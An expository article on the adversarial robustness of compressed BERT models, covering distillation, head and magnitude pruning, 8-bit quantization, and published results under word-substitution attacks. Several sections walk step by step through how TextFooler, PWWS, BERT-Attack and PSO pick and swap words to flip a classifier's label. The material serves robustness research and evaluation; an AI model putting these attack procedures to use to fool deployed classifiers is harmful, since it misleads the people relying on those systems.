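# Adversarial robustness of distilled, pruned and quantized language models

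## How BERT is compressed and how its robustness is measured

Compression makes a trained language model smaller or faster, usually so that it can run on a phone or handle many requests at low cost. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep answering correctly when someone has deliberately altered the input to cause an error. Engineers have mostly judged compressed models by clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unaltered test data. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) objected in *Beyond Preserved Accuracy* that this leaves out robustness and may hide a safety risk. A compressed model could match the original on every ordinary test and still be easier to fool or, less obviously, harder to fool.

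Much of the early work on this question used BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. BERT is an encoder, so it turns text into vectors of numbers that a classifier can use and does not write text. The standard version, BERT-base, has 12 layers and 110 million parameters (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*). Each layer has 12 attention heads, which compute how much each word should draw on the words around it, so the model has 144 heads in total.

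BERT's training has two stages, pre-training and fine-tuning. In pre-training, Google hid 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a corpus of 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia, and trained the network to predict them from the words on both sides. It also trained the network to predict whether one sentence followed another in the source. In fine-tuning, a user adds a single output layer and trains all the weights on labelled examples of one task. Fine-tuning took Devlin and colleagues at most an hour per task on one of Google's own chips.

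Most of the tasks that recur in the robustness literature come from GLUE, a collection of tests. In SST-2, the model classifies a film review as positive or negative. In MNLI, it decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In QQP, it decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Encoders like BERT are still in use. In *UltraBERT*, Park, Lee and Kang (2026) call them essential for work that does not involve generating text, such as retrieving documents and filtering training data.

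### Distillation

In distillation, a small model called the student learns to match the output probabilities of a full-size model called the teacher. These probabilities carry more information than the correct label alone. For example, if the teacher gives an MNLI pair 0.87 for "entailment", 0.12 for "neutral" and 0.02 for "contradiction", the student can learn both that "entailment" is right and that "neutral" is more plausible than "contradiction".

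The small probabilities are often too small to affect training much, so engineers soften them with a temperature T. If zᵢ is the model's raw score for class i, the softened probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Raw scores of 4, 2 and 0 give the probabilities above when T is 1. When T is 10, which Xu and colleagues used in some experiments, the same scores give 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27. The teacher and student use the same temperature during training, and the student uses a temperature of 1 afterwards.

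The usual training loss adds two terms:

L = α · CE(y, s) + (1 − α) · KL(t ‖ s)

Here y is the correct label, s the student's probabilities, t the teacher's softened probabilities, and α a weight between 0 and 1 that the engineer chooses. CE is the cross-entropy, −log of the probability that the student gives to the correct label. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σᵢ tᵢ log(tᵢ/sᵢ), with the student's probabilities softened in the same way. It is zero when the student's and teacher's softened probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Some papers write this second term as a cross-entropy between teacher and student, which trains the student identically because the two versions differ by an amount that depends only on the teacher.

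Neither term in the loss involves altered text. The loss trains the student to match the teacher on the training sentences, but their outputs can still differ on sentences that an attacker constructs.

DistilBERT is the best-known student of BERT-base. It has six layers and 66 million parameters, and Sanh, Debut and colleagues at Hugging Face introduced it in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (2019). They copied every second layer of BERT-base to get the student's starting weights, then trained it on BERT's own pre-training corpus for about 90 hours on eight graphics processors. Their three-part loss trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities for the hidden word, predict the hidden word itself, and point its internal vectors in the same direction as the teacher's. Starting from random weights instead of copied layers lowered the GLUE score by 3.69 points, more than dropping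 any one part of the loss did. Users fine-tune DistilBERT on labelled data like any other BERT model, with or without a teacher.

*TinyBERT* (Jiao, Yin and colleagues, 2019), from Huawei, matches the student to the teacher more closely. It does this at several depths by minimising the squared differences between their word vectors, attention matrices and layer outputs. The student's vectors can be shorter than the teacher's, so a small trainable matrix first converts them to the same length. The student learns first from the original BERT on general text, then from a fine-tuned BERT on task data, where it is also trained to match the teacher's output probabilities. Jiao and colleagues made a four-layer version with 14.5 million parameters and a six-layer version with 67 million.

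TinyBERT's task stage also uses extra data. For each training example, Jiao and colleagues made 20 variants by randomly replacing words with BERT's predictions or with neighbours in a table of word vectors. Word-substitution attacks alter text in a similar way, so a TinyBERT trained with the full recipe has trained on text much like the attacker's. A good robustness score might therefore be due as much to the extra data as to distillation.

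TinyBERT is easily confused with BERT-tiny, a two-layer model from a family of small BERTs that Iulia Turc and colleagues at Google presented in *Well-Read Students Learn Better* (2019). They pre-trained their small models directly on general text, as one would a full-size BERT, and used a teacher only afterwards. Jiao and colleagues also use the name "BERT-tiny" for a third model, their own baseline with 14.5 million parameters.

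The experiments use three other methods. BERT-PKD distills the model during fine-tuning on the task. MiniLM trains a student on its teacher's attention scores. BERT-of-Theseus trains a student by gradually swapping the teacher's layers for more compact substitutes, without a distillation loss.

### Pruning

Pruning removes parts of a trained model, and sparsity is the share removed. Magnitude pruning removes individual weights, starting with those closest to zero, which are assumed to contribute least to the output. *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (Du, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) applied it step by step during fine-tuning, so that the remaining weights could adjust. At 60% sparsity, about 44 million of BERT-base's weights remain. The removed weights become zeros and the layers keep their shape, which saves storage but gives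 no speed-up unless the hardware or software can skip the zeros.

Head pruning removes whole attention heads, starting with those that matter least to the model's predictions. This makes the model slightly faster because it removes complete blocks of computation. Xu and colleagues measured a speed-up of 1.2 times after removing 45% of the heads. Du and colleagues removed only 28 of the 144 heads, about 20%, because deeper cuts badly hurt clean accuracy in their set-up. The term "head-pruned BERT" can therefore refer to quite different models in different papers.

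A fair test of any of these methods needs a control model of the same size made without that method. Without one, researchers can't tell whether a loss of robustness comes from the method or from having fewer weights. Du and colleagues used two controls for the distilled models, each with six layers and 66 million parameters. One consisted of the first six layers of BERT-base, and the other was pre-trained from scratch.

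### Quantization

BERT normally stores each number in 32 bits. Quantization replaces these with numbers of lower precision, usually 8-bit integers, of which there are 256. Neshaei, Boreshban and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Quantization on the Robustness of Transformer-based Text Classifiers*, give the standard mapping between an original value r and its integer q:

r = S(q − Z)

S is the scale, the size of one step. Z is the zero point, the integer that stands for the value zero. The scale comes from dividing the range of the data by the range of the integers:

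S = (d_max − d_min) / (q_max − q_min)

Suppose a layer's weights run from −1.00 to 1.55 and are stored as integers from 0 to 255. The scale is 2.55 / 255 = 0.01, and the zero point is 100, because zero lies 100 steps above the lowest weight. A weight of 0.237 is 23.7 steps above zero, which the software rounds to 24 and stores as 24 + 100 = 124. When the model runs, the formula gives 0.01 × (124 − 100) = 0.24, an error of 0.003. Rounding changes no weight within the range by more than half a step, or 0.005. One unusually large weight would widen the range and make every step larger.

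The same mapping can apply to activations, the intermediate values the network computes for each input. Neshaei and colleagues used dynamic quantization, which calculates the scale and zero point while the model runs. This shrank their BERT file from 418 to 173 megabytes. Storing every number in 8 bits would have reduced the file to about a quarter of its original size, so part of the model must have stayed at higher precision.

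An engineer can introduce the rounding after fine-tuning or during it. Post-training quantization converts a fine-tuned model without further training, so the weights are those of the original plus small rounding errors. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding during fine-tuning. At each step, the software computes the output with rounded weights but updates a full-precision copy, which steers the weights towards values that still work once rounded. Both methods produce an 8-bit model, but Xu and colleagues tested them separately, and the results differ enough that "quantized BERT" is not a sufficient description of a model.

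### Word-substitution attacks

A word-substitution attack swaps words for near-synonyms until the model changes its answer. Most compression studies use TextFooler. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) designed it in *Is BERT Really Robust?* for an attacker who cannot see the model's weights but can submit text and read the label and confidence score.

One of their examples is a negative film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The attacked model was a recurrent network, an older type of text classifier, but the attack works the same way on BERT. The confidence scores in the steps below are invented for illustration.

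1. TextFooler deletes each word in turn and queries the model. If the model's confidence in "negative" is 0.95 for the full sentence and 0.70 without "contrived", that word scores 0.25. If a deletion by itself flips the label, the score also includes the rise in confidence for the new label.
2. It sorts the words by score and drops function words such as "the", since replacing those would wreck the grammar.
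3. For the top word it fetches up to 50 of the nearest words in an embedding, a table that gives every word a vector. The makers of this embedding adjusted it to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.
4. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech. It then puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and uses a separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, to score how close the new sentence is in meaning to the old one. Candidates below a set similarity drop out.
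5. It queries the target model on every version that is left. If any of them flips the label, TextFooler returns the one closest in meaning to the original and stops. If none does, it keeps the swap that lowered the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word in the ranking.

In this case, "contrived situations" became "engineered circumstances" and "totally" became "fully". After these changes to three of the twelve words, the network classified the review as positive.

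Much of the attack's effect comes from the ranking in the first step. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT still classified 68.3% of a set of film reviews correctly, against 11.5% under the full attack.

The minimum similarity required between a word and its substitute also varies between implementations of the attack. Jin and colleagues give it as 0.7. *BERT is Robust!* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) lists it as 0.5 for the version run from TextAttack, a public software library. A lower minimum admits more candidates and makes the attack stronger, so scores from different implementations are not strictly comparable.

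PWWS also replaces words one at a time, but it takes its substitutes from WordNet, a database that groups words into sets of synonyms. According to Hauser and colleagues, it places no further limits on a swap. BERT-Attack uses the 48 words that pre-trained BERT rates most likely for each position. These words fit the context but may not mean the same thing as the original. For example, "good" and "bad" fit equally well in most reviews. BERT-Attack requires a sentence similarity of only 0.2, compared with 0.878 for TextFooler, and it may change up to 40% of the words.

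Particle swarm optimization (PSO) draws substitute words from HowNet, a database that breaks word meanings down into basic units, and uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for a combination of swaps. The algorithm keeps many altered versions of the sentence at once and moves them towards the best found so far. It can find combinations that a word-by-word search would miss, but it takes more computing time. Neshaei and colleagues report that PSO took about four hours to generate their examples, while TextFooler took about one.

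### What the scores mean

After-attack accuracy is the share of all test examples that the model classifies correctly after the attack. Attack success rate is the share of originally correct examples that the attack turns into errors. On the film reviews just mentioned, BERT had a clean accuracy of 86.0% and an after-attack accuracy of 11.5%, so the attack success rate was (86.0 − 11.5)/86.0, or 86.6%.

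Comparisons of compressed models depend on whether robustness is measured by after-attack accuracy or attack success rate. Suppose a teacher has a clean accuracy of 90% and its student 80%, and an attack succeeds on half of the inputs each model classifies correctly. After-attack accuracy is then 45% for the teacher and 40% for the student. The student looks less robust by this measure, but the whole gap comes from its lower clean accuracy.

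Query count is the average number of times the attack submits text to the model before it succeeds or gives up. A higher count suggests that the model is harder to fool, but the count also rises with the length of the text. Against BERT, TextFooler needed an average of 166 queries for reviews of about 20 words and 1,134 for reviews of about 215 words. Query count is therefore only useful for comparing models on the same data.

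All three scores depend on whether the attack was direct or transferred. A direct attack searches for examples that fool the model being tested, while a transferred attack reuses examples found by searching against another model. Jin and colleagues tried both on the longer reviews. The direct attack cut BERT's accuracy to 13.6%, but BERT correctly classified 87.9% of the examples that had fooled a recurrent network.

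A model can thus look very robust because the attack was built for another one. This is a particular risk in compression studies, where researchers may be tempted to attack the original model once and reuse the adversarial examples. Neshaei and colleagues generated their examples beforehand and gave the same ones to the original and the quantized model, so at least one of the two was not attacked with examples built for it. A transferred attack is still a realistic test when the attacker can access the public original but not the deployed compressed copy.

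### Adversarial benchmarks

An attack produces new examples for each model, whereas an adversarial benchmark is a fixed test set that people wrote or filtered to defeat models. Several benchmarks target shortcuts, which are surface patterns that predict the label in the training data but not in general.

- **HANS** contains 30,000 artificial sentence pairs for testing models trained on MNLI. It targets the shortcut of answering "entailment" whenever the two sentences share their words, as with "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" and "The judge thanked the lawyer".
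- **PAWS** contains pairs of sentences that use nearly the same words but often differ in meaning, such as a question about flights from Oslo to Rome and one about flights from Rome to Oslo. Du and colleagues tested models trained on QQP with 677 of its question pairs and 8,000 pairs from Wikipedia.
- **FEVER-symmetric** tests fact verification, in which a model must decide whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. Its two versions, of 712 examples each, balance claims and evidence so that the wording of the claim no longer gives the answer away.
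- **AdvGLUE**, by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, has 4,978 test examples for five GLUE tasks, which they made with 14 attack methods that range from typos to sentences written by people. From the word-swapping and paraphrasing attacks they kept only examples that fooled three full-size models and on which at least four of five human annotators agreed with the original label.

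These benchmarks use the same sentences for every model, which makes comparisons simple. But for a compressed model, the automatically generated part of AdvGLUE amounts to a transferred attack, and HANS, PAWS and FEVER-symmetric involve no search against any model.

### Do the altered sentences keep their meaning?

The scores are valid only if the original label is still correct after the swaps. Jin and colleagues checked this with human judges on 100 altered sentences for each of two tasks. The judges gave the original and altered versions the same label 92% of the time for film reviews and 85% for sentence pairs.

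Later checks of TextFooler's examples were much less favourable. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) argued that people will call two passages "similar" if only a few words differ, whatever those words are. They instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, and TextFooler's examples scored an average of 3.28 on a scale of 1 to 5, close to "not sure". In one review, TextFooler changed "riveting" to "baffling" and "ride" to "motorbike".

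Hauser and colleagues showed crowdworkers 100 single-word swaps from each attack, with a few words of context, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the meaning survived. Only 24% of TextFooler's swaps reached "somewhat agree", compared with 13% for PWWS and 7% for BERT-Attack. Most attacks need several swaps, and the chance that all of them are acceptable falls quickly. If each swap has a 24% chance, three swaps all pass only 1.4% of the time. Based on how many words each attack typically changes, Hauser and colleagues estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks on BERT change the meaning.

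That estimate wrongly treats the swaps as independent, and it sets a stricter standard than a robustness test needs. If a review loses some of its meaning but is still plainly negative, a model that classifies it as positive has made a real mistake. The annotation behind AdvGLUE is more relevant because it asked people for the label. Wang and colleagues first removed examples that changed too many words or failed to transfer between models. They then removed 30–40% of the rest because annotators could not agree on a label, and another 20–30% because annotators agreed on a label different from the original. A large share of automatic attack examples, probably more than half, are therefore not valid tests of robustness.

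PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet, which lists them for every sense of a word, so it can choose one that doesn't fit the context, such as replacing "recommend" in a film review with "urge". In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) automatically checked 26,600 PWWS swaps and found that 20.2% matched the sense of the original word.

Morris and colleagues also measured how much of TextFooler's success comes from loose limits on its edits. They raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, based on human ratings, and added a grammar checker. The attack's success rate against BERT on short film reviews fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. Xu and colleagues used TextFooler unmodified, and Neshaei and colleagues ran their attacks from the TextAttack library. Neither paper reports a human check of the altered sentences, so some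 of the "errors" in their after-attack scores are probably reasonable answers to sentences whose meaning had changed.

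## Nine compressed versions of BERT under one word-substitution attack

Earlier work on image classifiers had found small networks easier to attack than large ones. To test whether this also holds for BERT, Xu and colleagues compared nine compressed versions under the same attack, TextFooler. They fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI as the teacher, attacked it and each compressed model directly, and reported averages over three runs.

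Two of the nine are 8-bit quantized models, one of which scored far higher than everything else, and the next section covers both. Another is the teacher with 45% of its attention heads removed. The other six have six layers each and run twice as fast as the teacher:

- **The truncated model** keeps the first six layers of the fine-tuned teacher. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned it again on the correct labels, without distillation, so it serves as the same-size control.
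- **Pure distillation** starts from the same six layers but learns only to match the teacher's softened probabilities. In the loss formula given earlier, this sets α to 0.
- **BERT-PKD** also starts from those layers. Its loss combines the correct labels, the teacher's probabilities and the teacher's internal vectors.
- **BERT-of-Theseus** starts from those layers too, and learns by standing in for parts of the teacher.
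- **DistilBERT and TinyBERT** are general-purpose students that other researchers had already distilled. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned them on MNLI without a teacher. This skips TinyBERT's task stage, so the word-replaced training data that could have flattered its robustness score played no part.

### Loyalty to the teacher

Clean accuracy does not show how closely a student resembles its teacher. Xu and colleagues proposed two measures of that resemblance. Label loyalty is the share of examples on which student and teacher give the same label, right or wrong:

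L_label = (1/N) · Σᵢ [studentᵢ = teacherᵢ]

The bracket is 1 when the two labels agree and 0 when they don't. The formula needs no correct labels, so an engineer can compute it on any text.

Probability loyalty compares the full set of probabilities. If P is the teacher's distribution for an example, Q the student's, and M the average of the two, then

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

L_prob = 1 − √JS(P, Q)

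JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Unlike the KL divergence in the distillation loss, it is always finite and has the same value whichever model comes first. With logarithms to base 2, L_prob runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the teacher gives the three MNLI labels 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the student gives them 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Both models choose the first label, so they agree fully by label loyalty, but their probability loyalty is 0.78. The difference matters for software that uses confidence scores, for instance to stop computing early on easy inputs.

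Label loyalty reflects changes that clean accuracy misses. DistilBERT's accuracy was only 2.1 points below the teacher's, but it gave a different label from the teacher on 11.1% of examples. Many of these changes cancelled out in the accuracy figure because the student corrected some of the teacher's errors while making new ones. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta et al., 2024) later applied a similar measure to larger models, counting "flips", or answers that change from correct to incorrect or the reverse. Label loyalty also reflects changes from one wrong label to another.

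The pattern has persisted in much larger models. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 published comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on a single task, for models with 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. The share of answers that flipped was typically about five times the difference in accuracy. In 128 of the 145 comparisons where the two models had identical accuracy, they got different questions right.

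High label loyalty is weak evidence that distillation has worked, though, because two fairly accurate models will agree on most examples however they were made. DistilBERT was not trained on this teacher's MNLI answers but still agreed with it 88.9% of the time, while the model trained only on those answers agreed 89.2% of the time.

### Results of the attack

The table leaves out the two quantized models. Clean accuracy is measured on MNLI's "matched" test set, whose sentences come from the same kinds of text as the training data. The attack success rates can be calculated from the two accuracies. All figures except layers and queries are percentages.

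| Model | Layers | Clean accuracy | Label loyalty | Probability loyalty | After-attack accuracy | Attack success rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (BERT-base) | 12 | 84.5 | 100 | 100 | 8.1 | 90.4 | 89.6 |
| Head-pruned BERT | 12 | 80.9 | 87.8 | 85.5 | 9.1 | 88.8 | 90.5 |
| BERT-of-Theseus | 6 | 81.8 | 88.1 | 82.5 | 8.3 | 89.9 | 89.7 |
| TinyBERT | 6 | 82.7 | 88.9 | 88.4 | 6.7 | 91.9 | 82.1 |
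| BERT-PKD | 6 | 81.3 | 88.9 | 89.0 | 6.4 | 92.1 | 81.9 |
| Pure distillation | 6 | 81.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 6.2 | 92.4 | 80.1 |
| DistilBERT | 6 | 82.4 | 88.9 | 88.4 | 5.9 | 92.8 | 80.8 |
| Truncated model | 6 | 81.1 | 87.7 | 84.9 | 4.4 | 94.6 | 78.0 |

The success rates are approximate because the clean scores and the attack results probably come from different sets of examples. The clean scores come from GLUE's test server, which keeps the correct labels private, and TextFooler needs those labels to select which answers to attack.

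The teacher's 8.1% is close to the 9.6% that Jin and colleagues reported for BERT on the matched set, down from 85.1% before their attack. The four distilled students scored lower, between 5.9% and 6.7%. Xu and colleagues found no significant difference in robustness between students distilled before fine-tuning, such as DistilBERT and TinyBERT, and those distilled during it. BERT-of-Theseus roughly equalled the teacher, and head-pruned BERT scored slightly higher.

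Loyalty did not predict robustness. Of the compressed models in the table, the one made by pure distillation had the highest probability loyalty and BERT-of-Theseus had the lowest, but BERT-of-Theseus did better under attack than the distilled model. Like the distillation loss, both loyalty measures use only ordinary text.

Xu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on the film reviews in SST-2. After-attack accuracy was 7.5% for the teacher, 7.2% for a distilled student and 8.1% for head-pruned BERT. The order is the same as on MNLI, but the gaps are smaller. Clean accuracies were 92.0%, 91.5% and 90.4%, in the same order, so the attack succeeded on 91.8%, 92.1% and 91.0% of the reviews that each model had classified correctly. The evidence that distillation reduces robustness therefore comes almost entirely from MNLI.

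### Same size, different robustness

The truncated model, pure distillation and BERT-of-Theseus have the same number of layers, the same starting weights and nearly equal clean accuracy (81.1%, 81.1% and 81.8%). Their after-attack accuracies were 4.4%, 6.2% and 8.3%. Size cannot explain these differences, so they must come from training or chance.

Cutting BERT to six layers and fine-tuning it in the ordinary way reduced robustness from the teacher's 8.1% to 4.4%. Pure distillation recovered about half of that loss, reaching 6.2%, and BERT-of-Theseus recovered all of it. Without the truncated model as a same-size control, distillation would seem to have caused a loss that came from removing layers.

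Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-of-Theseus*, had introduced the replacement method a year earlier. They named it after the ship in the philosophical puzzle, whose planks are replaced one at a time until none of the originals is left. It works as follows:

1. They divide the teacher's 12 layers into six pairs and assign one new layer to replace each pair.
2. For each batch of training examples, the software makes a random choice at each of the six positions. With probability p it uses the new layer, and otherwise the teacher's pair. If the vector entering position i is yᵢ, the output is yᵢ₊₁ = r · newᵢ(yᵢ) + (1 − r) · oldᵢ(yᵢ), where r is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.
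3. The mixed network classifies the examples, and training reduces its ordinary error on the correct labels. Only the new layers change. The teacher's layers, word vectors and output layer stay frozen.
4. The probability p rises steadily until it reaches 1. From then on the network contains only new layers, which continue training together.

Each new layer therefore trains with a constantly changing mixture of old and new neighbouring layers. Xu and colleagues (2020) compare this to dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any one part. A network trained with that kind of noise might also be less sensitive to the small internal changes that a swapped word causes. This is a plausible explanation for the 8.3%, but neither paper tested it.

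Other explanations are possible. BERT-of-Theseus may have had more training than the truncated model. In the 2021 experiment, p started at 0.5 and rose by 0.00002 per step, so it took 25,000 steps to reach 1. With batches of 128 and about 393,000 training examples, that is just over eight passes through the data. Xu and colleagues do not report how long they trained the truncated model. The frozen word vectors are another difference, and they could matter because the attack swaps words.

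Another result suggests that the replacement procedure affects robustness more than the loss does. Xu and colleagues trained a second BERT-of-Theseus with a distillation loss in place of the correct labels. Its probability loyalty rose from 82.5% to 91.4%, while its after-attack accuracy barely changed, from 8.3% to 8.0%.

### Why head pruning's gain disappears and returns

To rank the heads for pruning, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, attached an imaginary switch ξ to each head, which is 1 when the head is on and 0 when it is off. A head's importance is the average size of the change in the loss when its switch moves slightly:

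I = average of |∂L/∂ξ|

"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" ranks attention heads by how sensitive the loss is to masking them. It averages the absolute value of that sensitivity over examples, so that increases on some don't cancel decreases on others. The paper reports that BERT could lose up to 40% of its heads on MNLI with no noticeable harm, even without retraining, but that accuracy dropped sharply beyond that. Xu and colleagues pruned 45%, just past this point, and clean accuracy fell from 84.5% to 80.9%.

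Michel and colleagues estimate that attention accounts for about a third of BERT's parameters, so removing 45% of the heads removes only roughly 15% of the weights. Head-pruned BERT is still much larger than the six-layer students, and its score is little evidence of what happens when BERT is made small.

The pruned model's after-attack accuracy was 9.1%, one point above the teacher's. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned model again on the correct labels, clean accuracy recovered to 83.2% but after-attack accuracy fell to 7.2%. When they instead trained it to match the teacher, clean accuracy was 84.2% and after-attack accuracy was 8.3%.

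They suggest the cause is overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it handles other inputs less well. Removing heads might loosen that fit, and further fine-tuning would then restore it. They did not measure overfitting directly.

The recovery under distillation has a simpler explanation. Training made the distilled model behave much like the teacher again, and its robustness returned to the teacher's level instead of the pruned model's 9.1%. The distilled model agreed with the teacher on 93.3% of labels, far more than any model in the table, and its attack success rate was 90.1%, compared with the teacher's 90.4%.

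The small initial gain might also come from how the attack searches. TextFooler chooses words and substitutes based on the model's confidence, so a model with uninformative confidence scores can be hard to attack yet just as fragile. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* using DeBERTa, a later encoder of the same type as BERT. They rescaled its outputs so that its average confidence on film reviews rose from 97.1% to 99.98%. This changed none of its answers on ordinary text, but accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.8% to 54.4%. When confidence stays near 100%, deleting a word hardly changes the score, so the attack can't identify which words matter.

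Most of the apparent robustness disappeared when Raina and colleagues rescaled the outputs to a normal range before attacking. Xu and colleagues did not run this check, so a shift in confidence could explain head pruning's extra point. It is less likely to explain the robustness of BERT-of-Theseus, which stayed the same when distillation brought the model's probabilities much closer to the teacher's.

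### An attack that nearly always succeeds

Every model in the table scored between 4% and 9% after the attack. TextFooler turned about 90% of the teacher's correct answers and 93% of DistilBERT's into wrong ones, so both models effectively failed. In Jin and colleagues' tests on MNLI, the attack altered only about 15% of the words in texts that averaged 11 words, or fewer than two words per text.

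This is a floor effect, meaning the test is so hard that nearly every model scores close to the minimum. If a sentence fools one model after a single swap and another only after four, it counts as a failure for both. The comparison therefore depends on the few sentences that models still get right after the attack. Of the answers that were correct before the attack, 5.4% stayed correct for the truncated model and 10.1% for BERT-of-Theseus. The second rate is nearly twice the first, but the two models' after-attack accuracies differ by less than four points.

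With so few survivors, the number of attacked examples matters a great deal, and Xu and colleagues do not give it. Their margins of 0.1 to 0.2 points describe variation between runs and leave out the luck of which sentences were in the sample. If they attacked 1,000 examples, as Jin and colleagues did, and the scores are treated as independent, the results compare as follows:

- BERT-of-Theseus is 3.9 points above the truncated model, or about 3.6 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance.
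- The teacher is 1.9 points above pure distillation, or about 1.6 standard errors, which could be.
- Head-pruned BERT is 1.0 point above the teacher, or 0.8 standard errors, which is no evidence of a difference.

With 10,000 examples, all three gaps would be larger than chance alone would normally produce.

Query counts are less affected by the floor, since they also reflect how long a successful attack took. Attacks on the teacher, head-pruned BERT and BERT-of-Theseus took about 90 queries on average, and attacks on the other models took between 78 and 82. This supports the ranking by after-attack accuracy, but the two measures aren't fully independent, because a failed attack has to try every eligible word, which raises the average query count.

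A weaker attack would produce larger differences between the models' accuracies. One option is to randomly choose the words to replace, which left BERT with most of its accuracy in Jin and colleagues' test on film reviews.

A better option is to keep the search and tighten the limits on meaning, since this also removes many invalid examples. With the stricter limits described earlier, Morris and colleagues cut TextFooler's success rate against BERT on MNLI from 95.1% to 14.8%. At that rate, Xu and colleagues' teacher would have kept about 72% accuracy after the attack. The limit on word similarity had the largest effect. Without it, the success rate rose to 82.7%, compared with 44.4% without the limit on sentence similarity and 15.4% without the grammar check.

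Another weakness of TextFooler's sentence check is that it compares each new version with the one before it, so the meaning can drift over several swaps. Hauser and colleagues made it compare every version with the original sentence and added altered text to BERT's training data. Together, these changes reduced the attack's success rates from 85% to 16% and from 90% to 14%.

In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) showed that models can differ widely in accuracy even when an attack has limits. They capped the number of synonyms per word, the share of words changed and the number of queries, and attacked 1,000 examples per task. On news articles, ordinary BERT scored 19.1% under TextFooler, while 11 versions with defences against such attacks scored from 24.8% to 51.5%. All 12 models had clean accuracies within 3.4 points of each other. The defences explain much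 of the spread under attack, so compressed models would probably differ less. The limits also need adjusting to the task, since ordinary BERT still fell to 10.3% on long film reviews.

An attack can also be too weak, succeeding so rarely that after-attack accuracy mostly reflects clean accuracy. Running the same attack at several levels of strictness would avoid both problems and show whether BERT-of-Theseus keeps its lead over the truncated model when every swap has to preserve the meaning. If the lead disappeared under strict limits, it would apply mainly to sentences whose meaning the attack had changed.

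## Whether 8-bit quantization makes BERT harder to attack

The 8-bit model scored far above the other eight compressed models under TextFooler. Xu and colleagues made it by converting the fine-tuned teacher to 8-bit integers without further training. After-attack accuracy rose from 8.1% to 40.2% on MNLI and from 7.5% to 26.5% on SST-2, while the attack success rate fell from 90.4% to 50.2% and from 91.8% to 70.6%, respectively. If they attacked 1,000 sentences, the accuracy gain on MNLI is about 18 standard errors, so chance can't explain it.

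8-bit quantization lowered clean accuracy by 3.8 points on MNLI and 1.9 on SST-2, and made the model 1.8 times as fast on an ordinary processor. Xu and colleagues therefore recommended post-training quantization as the last compression step wherever speed and robustness both matter. An engineer who follows that advice gets a defence with almost no drawbacks if the result is sound, but will overestimate the model's robustness if it isn't.

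Neshaei and colleagues found similar gains with other software, two more attacks and a second model, DistilBERT. They downloaded fine-tuned models, quantized them, and tested each on 1,000 examples from SST-2 and from Emotion, a set of tweets labelled with one of six emotions. The table gives after-attack accuracy in percent, before and after quantization.

| Data and model | TextFooler | PSO | PWWS |
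|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT | 5.99 → 27.00 | 6.96 → 16.04 | 12.00 → 55.70 |
| SST-2, DistilBERT | 3.69 → 26.95 | 6.96 → 16.54 | 14.20 → 45.50 |
| Emotion, BERT | 2.00 → 19.90 | 7.78 → 13.53 | 6.90 → 29.30 |
| Emotion, DistilBERT | 1.51 → 15.71 | 5.66 → 9.74 | 5.40 → 27.30 |

The quantized model did better in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 18.68 points. Its clean accuracy fell by at most 0.7 points, much less than the drop Xu and colleagues found on MNLI.

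Neshaei and colleagues also compared quantization with adversarial training, a standard defence that adds attacked examples to the training data. They ran TextFooler on 10% of the training set and retrained BERT with the results. On Emotion, this raised after-attack accuracy from 2.00% to 5.25%, while quantization raised it to 19.90%. On MR, another set of film reviews, adversarial training raised it from 5.25% to 18.70% and quantization to 41.65%. They concluded that quantization protects a model better and adds no computation to training.

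Neshaei and colleagues attribute the gain to the lower precision itself, because a model with coarser numbers should react less to small changes in its input. Xu and colleagues instead suggest that quantization acts as regularization, meaning that it reduces overfitting, as they also suggested for head pruning.

### The same precision without the gain

Xu and colleagues' own results are evidence against 8-bit precision as the cause of the robustness. They made several 8-bit models using different methods, and only some of them resisted the attack. All figures below are for MNLI, and all except the query counts are percentages.

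| Model | Clean accuracy | After-attack accuracy | Attack success rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 32-bit | 84.5 | 8.1 | 90.4 | 89.6 |
| Quantized after training | 80.7 | 40.2 | 50.2 | 91.6 |
| Quantization-aware training | 83.4 | 6.8 | 91.8 | 82.7 |
| Quantized, then fine-tuned | 82.9 | 7.1 | 91.4 | 84.5 |
| Quantized, then distilled | 84.1 | 7.5 | 91.1 | 86.1 |
| Head-pruned and distilled, then quantized | 80.8 | 38.4 | 52.5 | 90.9 |
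| BERT-of-Theseus with distillation, then quantized | 80.2 | 36.5 | 54.5 | 91.3 |

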